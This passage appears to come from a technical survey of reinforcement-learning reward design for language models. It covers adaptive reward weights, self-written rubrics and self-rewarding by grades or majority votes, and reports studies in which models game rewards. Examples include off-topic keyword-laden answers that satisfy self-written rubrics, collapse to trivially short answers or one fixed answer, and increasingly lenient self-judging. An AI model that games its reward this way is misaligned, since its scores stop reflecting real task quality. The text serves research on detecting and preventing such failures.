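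This rule does not use the current score. A reward that the model already earns every time has no gradient, so it loses weight to the others, which is the reverse of easy-objective drift. A reward that the model never earns also has no gradient and loses weight. Scale still matters, because doubling a reward quadruples the contribution of its own gradient. Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by making every reward either 0 or 1.

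In the main experiment, with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares the rule's results with those of fixed equal weights, averaged over the checkpoints with the best tradeoffs.

| Training method | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
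| GRPO | Gradient rule | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient rule | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient method. With both methods the answers became shorter even though conciseness counted for less.

This rule is guided only by gradients from training problems. In a second method from Lu and colleagues, the user fixes the weights, and the system tests the model on held-out problems after every step. It then multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the new model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. This method gave less consistent results. With standard GRPO, the factor should have little effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the rewards.

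### Drift under fixed weights

A system can drift toward an easy reward even if nobody changes the weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can pursue either a primary reward, such as correctness, or an easier auxiliary one, such as brevity. In one setting, when the model aims for brevity, its answer is always short and is correct 10% of the time. When it aims for correctness, its answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time.

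| Behavior | Correct | Short | Average sum of the two rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim for brevity | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Aim for correctness | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The sum is higher for brevity because the model can earn that reward every time. Li and colleagues prove that average GRPO updates then lead the model to aim only for brevity, even if it starts out aiming for correctness nine times as often as brevity. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for satisfying one than neither. It assumes that brevity is the more reliable reward and that the model sometimes fails at correctness.

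Reducing the weight on brevity doesn't always reduce its effect on training. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, four of them are short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.05 and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.05, which gives the short answers an advantage of +1. They would get the same advantage if the weight were 1.

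The paper's defense, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer also gets the primary one. With the setting the paper uses, a correct answer gets 0.5, a correct and short one gets 1, and a wrong one gets 0. In the example, aiming for correctness then gives an average reward of 0.51, and aiming for brevity gives 0.10.

Li and colleagues tested this on math problems with two auxiliary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers, which are correct on only about 5% of the problems. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, where success means at least one correct answer in four attempts.

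| Training reward | Success with brevity reward | Length in tokens | Success with negative-answer reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Sum of both | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

Nine-token answers are bare guesses. MO-GRPO had worked for translation but collapsed here, probably because the main problem was now how reliably the model could earn each reward, not how much the rewards varied. With the negative-answer reward, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights were safe on this model, but they made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B give negative answers almost every time.

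Equal weights on accuracy and conciseness did not cause such a collapse in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Their model already solved most of its problems, while Li and colleagues trained smaller models on hard problems. This may explain the difference, because in the theoretical model the extra reward for brevity shrinks as correctness becomes more reliable.

Gating depends on choosing the right primary reward. Li and colleagues automate this choice. They briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone, then pick the reward that moves its copy least from the starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that exploiting a reward usually requires behavior the original model almost never shows. In every setting they tried, this rule picked correctness as the primary reward.

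However, the rule could also pick a reward that is too easy. If the model already writes in English every time, training it only on a reward for writing in English would barely change it. If that reward were the primary one, the gate would always be open and would protect nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model does not guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants.

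### Whether any system closes the loop

No published system appears to predict reward weights, generate under them and then train the predictor on the resulting weighted score, though the literature is large and one may exist. The corner solution is therefore still a prediction about what such a system would do.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes the nearest system. One network writes a reward formula, and a second network trains to maximize it. The first network's own reward is an outside measure, the second network's success rate or accuracy on validation tasks. A formula that is easy to satisfy therefore helps the first network only if it teaches the second to do the tasks.

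The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this two-level design to work by Sorg and colleagues in 2010. It also warns that when the upper level learns from differences between training runs, random variation between the runs can hide which reward was better.

Mancelle-3B also generates under its own predictions, but Castillo and colleagues do not reward its predictor for choosing features that the generator then expresses well.

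*RESTRAIN* (2025) compares fixed weights with weights updated during training, though it weights prompts rather than rewards. It trains a model without access to correct answers and gives more weight to prompts that the model answers more consistently. If the weights were updated during training, the model's rising confidence could increase them, which could raise its confidence further. *RESTRAIN* therefore computes the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model, and this gave better results than updating them.

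## Models that write the criteria they are graded by

A model that sets reward weights can only rebalance qualities that someone else has listed, while one that writes its own rubric also chooses the qualities. Several published systems now train models on rubrics the models wrote themselves, so there is experimental evidence on whether the rubrics get easier.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

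Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula. A judge model marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wₖ cₖ / Σ wₖ, summed over all criteria k,

where c is the mark and w the weight. They weight essential criteria 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one therefore gets 1.3/2 = 0.65. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single grade, which worked somewhat better in their tests.

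In their system, stronger outside models wrote the rubrics before training began, so the model in training could exploit gaps in a rubric but could not change it. A model that writes its own rubric can set easier criteria. It can also leave out the points its answers get wrong, because it lacks the same knowledge when it writes the rubric as when it answers.

### One model in every role

In Lyu and colleagues' Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA), the same model creates subtasks, writes rubrics for them, does the work and grades it. When grading, the model first decides whether the child agent assigned a subtask completed it. If not, the score is 0. If so, the model grades each criterion from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum is the child's reward. The top-level agent is rewarded for the outcome of the whole task, which a program checks.

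Three measures keep the rubrics from drifting. The parent finalizes each rubric before the child starts. The child's score is used to train only the work, not the rubric writing. Rubric writing is trained separately against verified outcomes, in two of every twenty updates.

For those updates, the program copies the state of the environment at the moment of delegation and runs the subtask eight times. An outside check gives each attempt i an outcome yᵢ, and the rubric gives it a score sᵢ. The loss is

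L = average of max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ) over all pairs with yᵢ > yⱼ,

and the rubric writer's reward is −L. The margin δ is how far a better attempt must score above a worse one.

Suppose the subtask is to craft a pickaxe and the margin is 0.2. The model succeeds in one attempt. In another, it only gathers the wood but reports that it has finished, and the grader accepts the report.

| What the rubric mostly asks | Score of the success | Score of the failure | Loss |
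| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the pickaxe in the inventory? | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Did the agent report clearly? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Did the agent use few steps? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the writer's reward were the average score, the rubric about clear reporting would be best, since both attempts get full marks on it. Under the ranking loss, the rubric about the inventory is best. The program skips any group in which all eight attempts succeed or all fail, because there is nothing to rank.

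The loss does not control how generous a rubric is overall, since scores of 1.0 and 0.7 give the same loss as 0.5 and 0.2. Generosity matters when the model trains on the work, because the program compares a child's score with the success rate of other attempts at the whole task. If that rate is 60%, a child that scores 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.3 even if its own tree fails. A generous rubric could therefore reinforce mediocre work, although no update rewards the writer for being generous.

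### What rubric training added

Lyu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on two games. In TextCraft-Synth, agents craft items from recipes, and a program can check every subtask. In TextWorld-Sync, several agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. No program can check these subtasks, so an outside language model labels them as successes or failures for the rubric training.

The comparison method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), rewards each subtask based on an outside pass-or-fail verdict. The full version of SERA also rewards delegations in solved tasks according to how much of the work they organized.

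| Training | Success on TextCraft-Synth | Success on TextWorld-Sync |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAO | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| Self-written rubrics, no rubric training | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Self-written rubrics with rubric training | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Full SERA, with the delegation reward | 74.31% | 65.07% |

Full SERA beat RAO by 5.38 points on crafting and 13.14 on cooking. Rubric training alone accounts for 2.58 and 9.16 of those points. On the cooking tasks, full SERA called the outside judge about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 for RAO.

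On the crafting tasks, Lyu and colleagues also had Kimi, an outside frontier model, write and apply the rubrics. The success rate was 73.10%, slightly above the 72.26% for untrained self-written rubrics and below the 74.84% for trained ones. The trained rubrics' lead over Kimi's is small, given that results varied by more than a point between random seeds. Using a single self-written rubric for all subtasks did clearly worse, at 67.77%.

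### Co-adaptation as argument and as measurement

Lyu and colleagues argue that the rubrics and the work would adapt to each other if the task reward also trained rubric writing, but they did not train such a version. Their closest experiment removes rubric training by dropping the ranking loss, while keeping the other two guards. Rubrics could then change only as a side effect of training on the work. This version beat RAO on crafting and roughly matched it on cooking, so the side effect did no obvious harm. But the reported results are success rates, which don't measure whether the rubrics became easier to satisfy.

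One run tests fairly directly whether learning to judge work makes the model better at doing it. It adds rubric training to RAO, where rubric scores never reward the work, so any benefit must come through the shared weights. The success rate rose from 68.93% to 72.47% on crafting but fell from 51.93% to 45.62% on cooking.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes a run with fewer safeguards. In each round, the current model researches a set of questions and writes a rubric for each. A judge model scores its answers against those rubrics, the model trains on the scored answers, and the updated model writes the rubrics for the next round. No step compares the rubrics with verified outcomes. However, the reward still does not directly train the model to write rubrics.

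The recommended limit is two or three rounds. As a stress test, the study continued to five with a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Round | Average score on its own rubrics | Average on three outside research tests | Scores at 0 or at least 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.19 | Training collapsed | 77% |

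By round 4, the model's score on its own rubrics had nearly tripled, while its outside score had fallen by more than half. Both easy-objective drift and ordinary reward hacking would produce this pattern. The study favors reward hacking, because the round 4 model wrote fluent but off-topic answers with the expected format and keywords. Grading those answers against the round 1 rubrics would help separate the two explanations, but the study does not report doing this.

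Two other results suggest that easier rubrics do not fully explain the decline. The share of an 8-billion-parameter model's rubrics with a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in round 1 to 41.7% in round 2, so the rubrics were becoming more specific. A 14-billion-parameter model also got worse after round 2, but its score on its own rubrics fell.

The share of extreme scores gave an early warning. The study proposes stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round, which would have ended the run at round 3. The KL divergence gave no warning because it was measured each round from the previous round's model, and so it shrank through round 4.

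### Paying the writer for criteria that track correct answers

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics written by a model to grade that model's reasoning about math problems. In its system, RLCER, the model attempts each problem eight times. The same model, given a different prompt, then reads an attempt and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate, frozen verifier marks which attempts meet each criterion.

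A criterion is valid if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. Only valid criteria count toward the reward for reasoning. The rubric writer's reward is

number of valid criteria / number of criteria written,

plus a point for correct format.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right, and the writer proposes three criteria:

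| Criterion | Right answers that meet it | Wrong answers that meet it | Correlation | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks the result | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Uses headings | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | No |
| Writes in full sentences | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Undefined | No |

The writer gets a reward of 1/3. A criterion that every attempt meets earns it nothing, so the reward gives it no reason to write trivial criteria. The format rule also discourages them, because the writer must score the attempt it has just read below the middle of the rubric's scale.

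Sheng and colleagues tested whether such rubrics are useful on their own by training only on the rubric scores, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved steadily. When they replaced the rubric scores with random numbers, accuracy did not improve and at times dropped suddenly.

Correct answers still influenced the training because they determined which criteria were valid. Consider a meaningless criterion that each attempt meets with probability one half. If four of the eight answers are right, the criterion will pass the validity test by chance 36% of the time. When it passes, right answers will meet it 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, on average. The test alone can therefore turn noise into a reward for correct answers. The random numbers did not go through this test, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the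 criteria from the value of the test. Random marks filtered by the same test would have been a better control.

There is other evidence that the criteria had some content. Adding them to the prompt as hints improved the model's answers. During training, meeting the criteria became more strongly correlated with answering correctly, while this correlation stayed flat in a version that rewarded the writer only for correct format.

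Comparing those two versions also provides evidence about drift. The model trained with only the format reward satisfied its rubrics more and more easily, while the rubric score of the model trained with the validity reward fell during training. The format-only model therefore scored higher on its own rubrics, but it was less accurate.

The full system, which also rewards correct answers, did modestly better than a system that rewards only correct answers. For the model with eight billion parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 34.8% to 37.5%. Results improved on six of seven tests and fell on one.

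### Whether spread makes a good rubric

A rubric is useful for training only if it gives different scores to different attempts. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to train a model that writes research reports. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria for each question from search results. At every training step, it compares several reports from the model being trained and adds criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. The program then removes any criterion on which all reports score the same and keeps those with the highest standard deviation in scores.

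Removing criteria with no spread costs nothing, because subtracting the group's average would cancel them anyway. The ranking has more effect. If a share p of the reports meets a yes-or-no criterion, its standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)),

which is 0.5 when half the reports meet it, 0.3 when 90% do, and 0 when all do. The ranking therefore favors criteria of middling difficulty and drops those that have become easy.

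The evolving criteria raised the average over three benchmarks by as much as two points more than the initial criteria alone. The rubric writer here is an outside model, but Shao and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, the model they started training from, as both writer and judge. After 1,000 steps, the average over four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models filled both roles.

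Lyu and colleagues found that rewarding spread did harm. They added a reward for rubrics that spread out the scores of a group of attempts, and success on the crafting tasks fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. That is worse than with no rubric training at all. Their explanation is that spread carries no information about whether the better attempts got the higher scores:

| Attempts | Scores | Standard deviation | Ranking loss with a margin of 0.2 |
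| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A success and a failure | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A success and a failure | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two failures | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | None: nothing to rank |

The two failures produce the most spread in scores, although the difference between their scores may be meaningless. Lyu and colleagues add that when agents invent their own subtasks, spread depends more on how hard the subtasks are than on how good the rubric is.

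The two findings are compatible because the systems use spread differently. Shao and colleagues use it to choose among criteria, and their writer never trains on it. Their writer sees search results and describes what makes some reports better, so high scores probably go to better reports before the ranking begins. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the writer learned to produce spread, and the same model then trained on the resulting scores. Lyu and colleagues adapted this reward from another system, EvoRubrics, so they did not test the rule in DR Tulu. RLCER's validity test also requires some spread, but the scores must favor correct answers.

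Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, try to give spread a direction without any outside labels. One model writes both rubrics and answers, and a frozen judge scores the answers. When a rubric barely separates a varied group of answers, the program stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It later rewards new rubrics for widening the gap between them:

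reward = new gap / max(|old gap|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1.

If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.04 earns 0.8, and a gap of the same size in the opposite direction earns −0.8. The system had the highest average of the methods compared and beat the strongest fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks.

It is unclear how much the direction contributed. The stored pairs come from groups with nearly equal scores, so their original order may be close to chance. When scores tie, an arbitrary rule sets the order. The system also skips updates on groups that provide little information, and this may explain much of the gain. In Chen and colleagues' run with a fixed schedule, every answer got the same score in 27% to 32% of groups through step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000.

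### What self-written rubrics leave out

A rubric can also be too easy from the start because it is incomplete. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Models picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with their own. The models could check explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a request only implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

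In a blind check of 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B, *C2* (2026) found that 21.3% lacked a key requirement and 26.3% contained irrelevant criteria. Training the model to write rubrics that separate answers better cut these shares to 10.0% and 12.5%. The training also raised the share of overly strict rubrics from 12.5% to 18.8%.

These omissions fit the pattern described in *Deep Research as Rubric*, a lean toward generic qualities such as clarity and relevance. Generic criteria also make weak rewards. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one fixed list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", worked worse than writing rubrics for each question. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 training steps, starting from an average score of 54.7. The average ended at 54.8 with a general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written from the model's memory, and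 56.7 with rubrics based on search results.

Gunjal and colleagues measured the value of outside knowledge on medical conversations:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
| --- | --- |
| A judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

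Even rubrics written without a reference answer were much better than none, and access to one closed the gap with human authors.

Rubrics can also contain mistakes. In the first round of *Deep Research as Rubric*, one self-written rubric gave credit for recommending that a stroke patient take warfarin and a newer blood thinner at the same time, which contradicts standard practice. The next round's rubric dropped this advice and listed correct doses.

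Training a model on an incomplete rubric can make its answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training, using strong judges to rule out most grading errors. The judges favored the trained model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. Training had improved what the rubric listed at the expense of qualities it left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

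Updating the rubric during training is only a partial remedy because the new criteria respond only to behavior the model has already shown, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out. *RubricArmor* instead simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and fixes the weaknesses before training starts.

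## Models that reward their own answers

A model can also judge its answers directly, without a rubric, so that its judgment is both the objective and the score. This judgment can be a written grade or a statistic, such as how often the model repeats an answer or how confident it is in its words.

### Grading, pairing and retraining

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own grades. Each round had four steps:

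1. A fixed outside model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the program averaged the grades.
4. The program paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one, dropped ties, and trained the model on the pairs.

The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round. People had written the grading instructions, which gave a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They had also written the 3,200 answers the model first trained on, and their rankings determined which 1,630 grading examples it learned from.

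In the table, round 1 is the model after this initial training, before it learned from any of its own grades.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

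The model got better at both answering and judging, although it received no new examples of grading. The gains were mostly in writing and general knowledge. Length may explain part of the higher win rate, because the answers more than doubled in length and judge models tend to favor long ones. A blind comparison on 50 prompts also favored the later rounds, but the people who judged it had written the paper.

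This loop does not directly train the model to grade leniently. Training uses only the order of the grades, so adding a point to every grade would leave the pairs unchanged. If leniency pushed many answers to the maximum of 5, they would tie, leaving fewer pairs to train on. A consistent preference, such as one for long answers, does affect the order, and each round can strengthen it.

### Training the judge as well

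*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the "meta-judge". The model writes answers, grades them, and then compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the better one. Training on these choices is meant to improve its grading. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The study also limited answer length. For example, if the grades for a prompt run from 3 to 5, its main setting uses the shortest answer graded 4.2 or higher as the preferred answer and the longest graded 3.8 or lower as the rejected one. Answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and 2,003 after the fourth.

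The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. Both methods used the length limit.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Training the judge made it more lenient. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7, even though the answers still came from the original, untrained model. The study trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and it lists the growing biases among the reasons it made no further progress.

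The win rate kept rising anyway, perhaps because the order of the grades was still informative. The judge had begun to give fractional grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions specified whole points, and these let it distinguish between answers near the top of the scale.

It is less clear that better judging explains the advantage over plain self-rewarding. After round 4, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs of answers and the untrained judge on 53.0%, a difference of about eight pairs. When each judge picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the two judges equally often.

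Other experiments found that the gains from self-rewarding run out quickly. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a model that judged its own answers fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the decline.

*CREAM* (2024) relies less on the model's preferences when successive versions of the model rank the same answers differently. Over two rounds of self-rewarding, CREAM raised Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.4% to 81.7%, while ordinary self-rewarding lowered it to 77.5%. A version that graded answers through a written prompt, as Yuan and colleagues did, lost accuracy on four of the five tests.

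Later systems changed what the model judges. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model grades single steps of reasoning instead of whole answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that a model trained with DPO contains a second judge. This *implicit reward* is

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

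which measures how much more likely answer y to prompt x has become since some reference version of the model. It needs no written verdict, only the model's own probabilities.

### Why rewarding confidence sharpens a model

Other methods reward confidence directly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the self-reward as the log-probability of an answer under the current model. To see what such a reward does, let π be the current model, π′ the new one and r(y) the reward for answer y. The formula for the best selector under a KL penalty of strength β applies to answers too:

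π′(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β).

If the reward is r(y) = log π(y), the new model is π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1, the new model squares the old probabilities and rescales them, so two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. Shifting probability toward answers that were already likely is called *sharpening*.

A majority vote has a similar effect. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of 40%, a second answer has 30%, and the rest share the remaining 30%. With β = 1, the update multiplies the weight of the most common answer by e ≈ 2.72:

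0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 1.087 / 1.687 ≈ 64%.

The second answer falls to 0.3/1.687, or about 18%. Repeating the step from the new probabilities gives 83% and 8%.

| Round | Most common answer, and average reward | Accuracy if that answer is right | Accuracy if the second answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 3% |

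The reward is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is improving. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities rise past 64% because each round penalizes KL divergence from the latest model. Penalizing divergence from the original model instead would keep them at 64%.

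He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the same step for majority voting and extend the analysis to other rewards based on a model's own outputs. They also trained a small model on 25 math problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability of its words as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, its top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

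Sharpening can still raise accuracy across a set of problems. If the most common answer is right on 70% of the problems and the probabilities are as in the table, accuracy starts at 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37% and approaches 70%. A model trained this way learns to give in one attempt the answer that previously required a majority vote. Under the formula, accuracy would then stay at 70%, but in practice it often falls far below that.

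### The rise and the fall

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its 32 answers to each problem. At its best, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original on three held-out competition tests. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak score of a model trained on the correct answers.

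On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped steeply. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on correct answers did not cause this decline. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the best version by testing on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training early.

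A model that gives one answer to every question always agrees with itself and earns the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. On one question about how much sucrose to dissolve and another about the top speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning reached the correct result, but its final answer was 0. Both answers received a reward of 1.

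This is a strong form of easy-objective drift. The vote sets the target, training moves it to an answer the model can always produce, and accuracy falls. The model could still solve the problems, since the correct results still appeared in its reasoning.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to two wordings of the same question. Voting accuracy stayed stable with this method, while it fell sharply with plain majority voting. A model that gave every question the same answer would also agree across wordings, so agreement alone cannot rule out a collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over.

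He et al. compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems. All five helped at first and later failed in different ways.

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of each next-word distribution from a uniform one | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all words | Very short answers |
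| Sequence log-probability | Average log-probability of the words | Repetition |
| Token entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-word answer 0.00003, so the product favors short answers. Averaging removes that advantage but favors repetition, because once a model has started repeating a phrase, it can predict the next word almost perfectly, and more repetitions improve the average.

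He and colleagues also varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Almost every setting eventually led to a decline, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. They conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind, but one of their runs has not collapsed so far. It used a version of Qwen already trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the accuracy of its rewards stayed above 80% throughout training. In the same comparison, the accuracy for the Qwen base model fell to nearly zero by step 200.

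### Using the collapse as a forecast

He et al. turned these differences between models into a measure, the *Model Collapse Step*, which is the training step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The measure predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the improvement from allowing 256 attempts at a problem instead of one.

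The seven test runs collapsed after 14 to 195 steps and used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. The test could therefore save a developer money when choosing a base model, although it was tried on only seven. Someone has to supply correct answers for the test, because he and his colleagues define the reward's accuracy as how often it matches the reward based on the correct answer. They nevertheless say that the test needs no correct answers.

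### Why more problems can make it worse

Collapse also depends on the size of the training set. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. For 32 and 512 problems, each outcome held across three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of a math competition also worked and improved results on a second competition. Majority voting therefore seems fairly safe for adapting a model to a small test set.

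A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on two other tests rose. The model can't have gained this accuracy by learning the right answers to the training problems. It may have learned to format its answers properly, or become more consistent on other problems where its preferred answer was right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains in this kind of training may also come from rewards unrelated to correctness, which can help some models, or from test problems that leaked into the models' earlier training data.

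He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific mechanism, based on the parameters that different problems share. In his simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, v could be a general preference for some number or format. If p is the probability of plus and the model votes among three answers, the average update to z is proportional to

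F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is, so each problem moves toward its current favorite.

Two problems with p = 60% and p = 40% give updates to v of +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance raises v slightly, so that the probabilities become about 65% and 45%, the updates become +0.067 and −0.025, and their sum raises v further. When the model is more confident, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the same increase in v gives updates of +0.064 and −0.080, which together lower v again. A chance preference shared by all problems grows if the favorite answers have probabilities below 79% and shrinks if they are above that.

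Training is then a race. A problem's own number changes only when that problem comes up, which is one Nth of the time with N problems. The shared number changes at every step. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, and the shared preference has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F(a) is the update at the model's initial confidence, and F\* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value F can take. In simulations, the numerator is effectively about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and favorite answers that start at 62%, the formula gives a threshold of about 500 problems, and the simulations put it at 536.

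Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because the model gave every problem the same answer. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to roughly a quarter of its value. Initial confidence matters even more. The threshold was 189 problems when favorite answers started at 54% and 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they started above 79%, no run collapsed at any size, even with ten times as much training.

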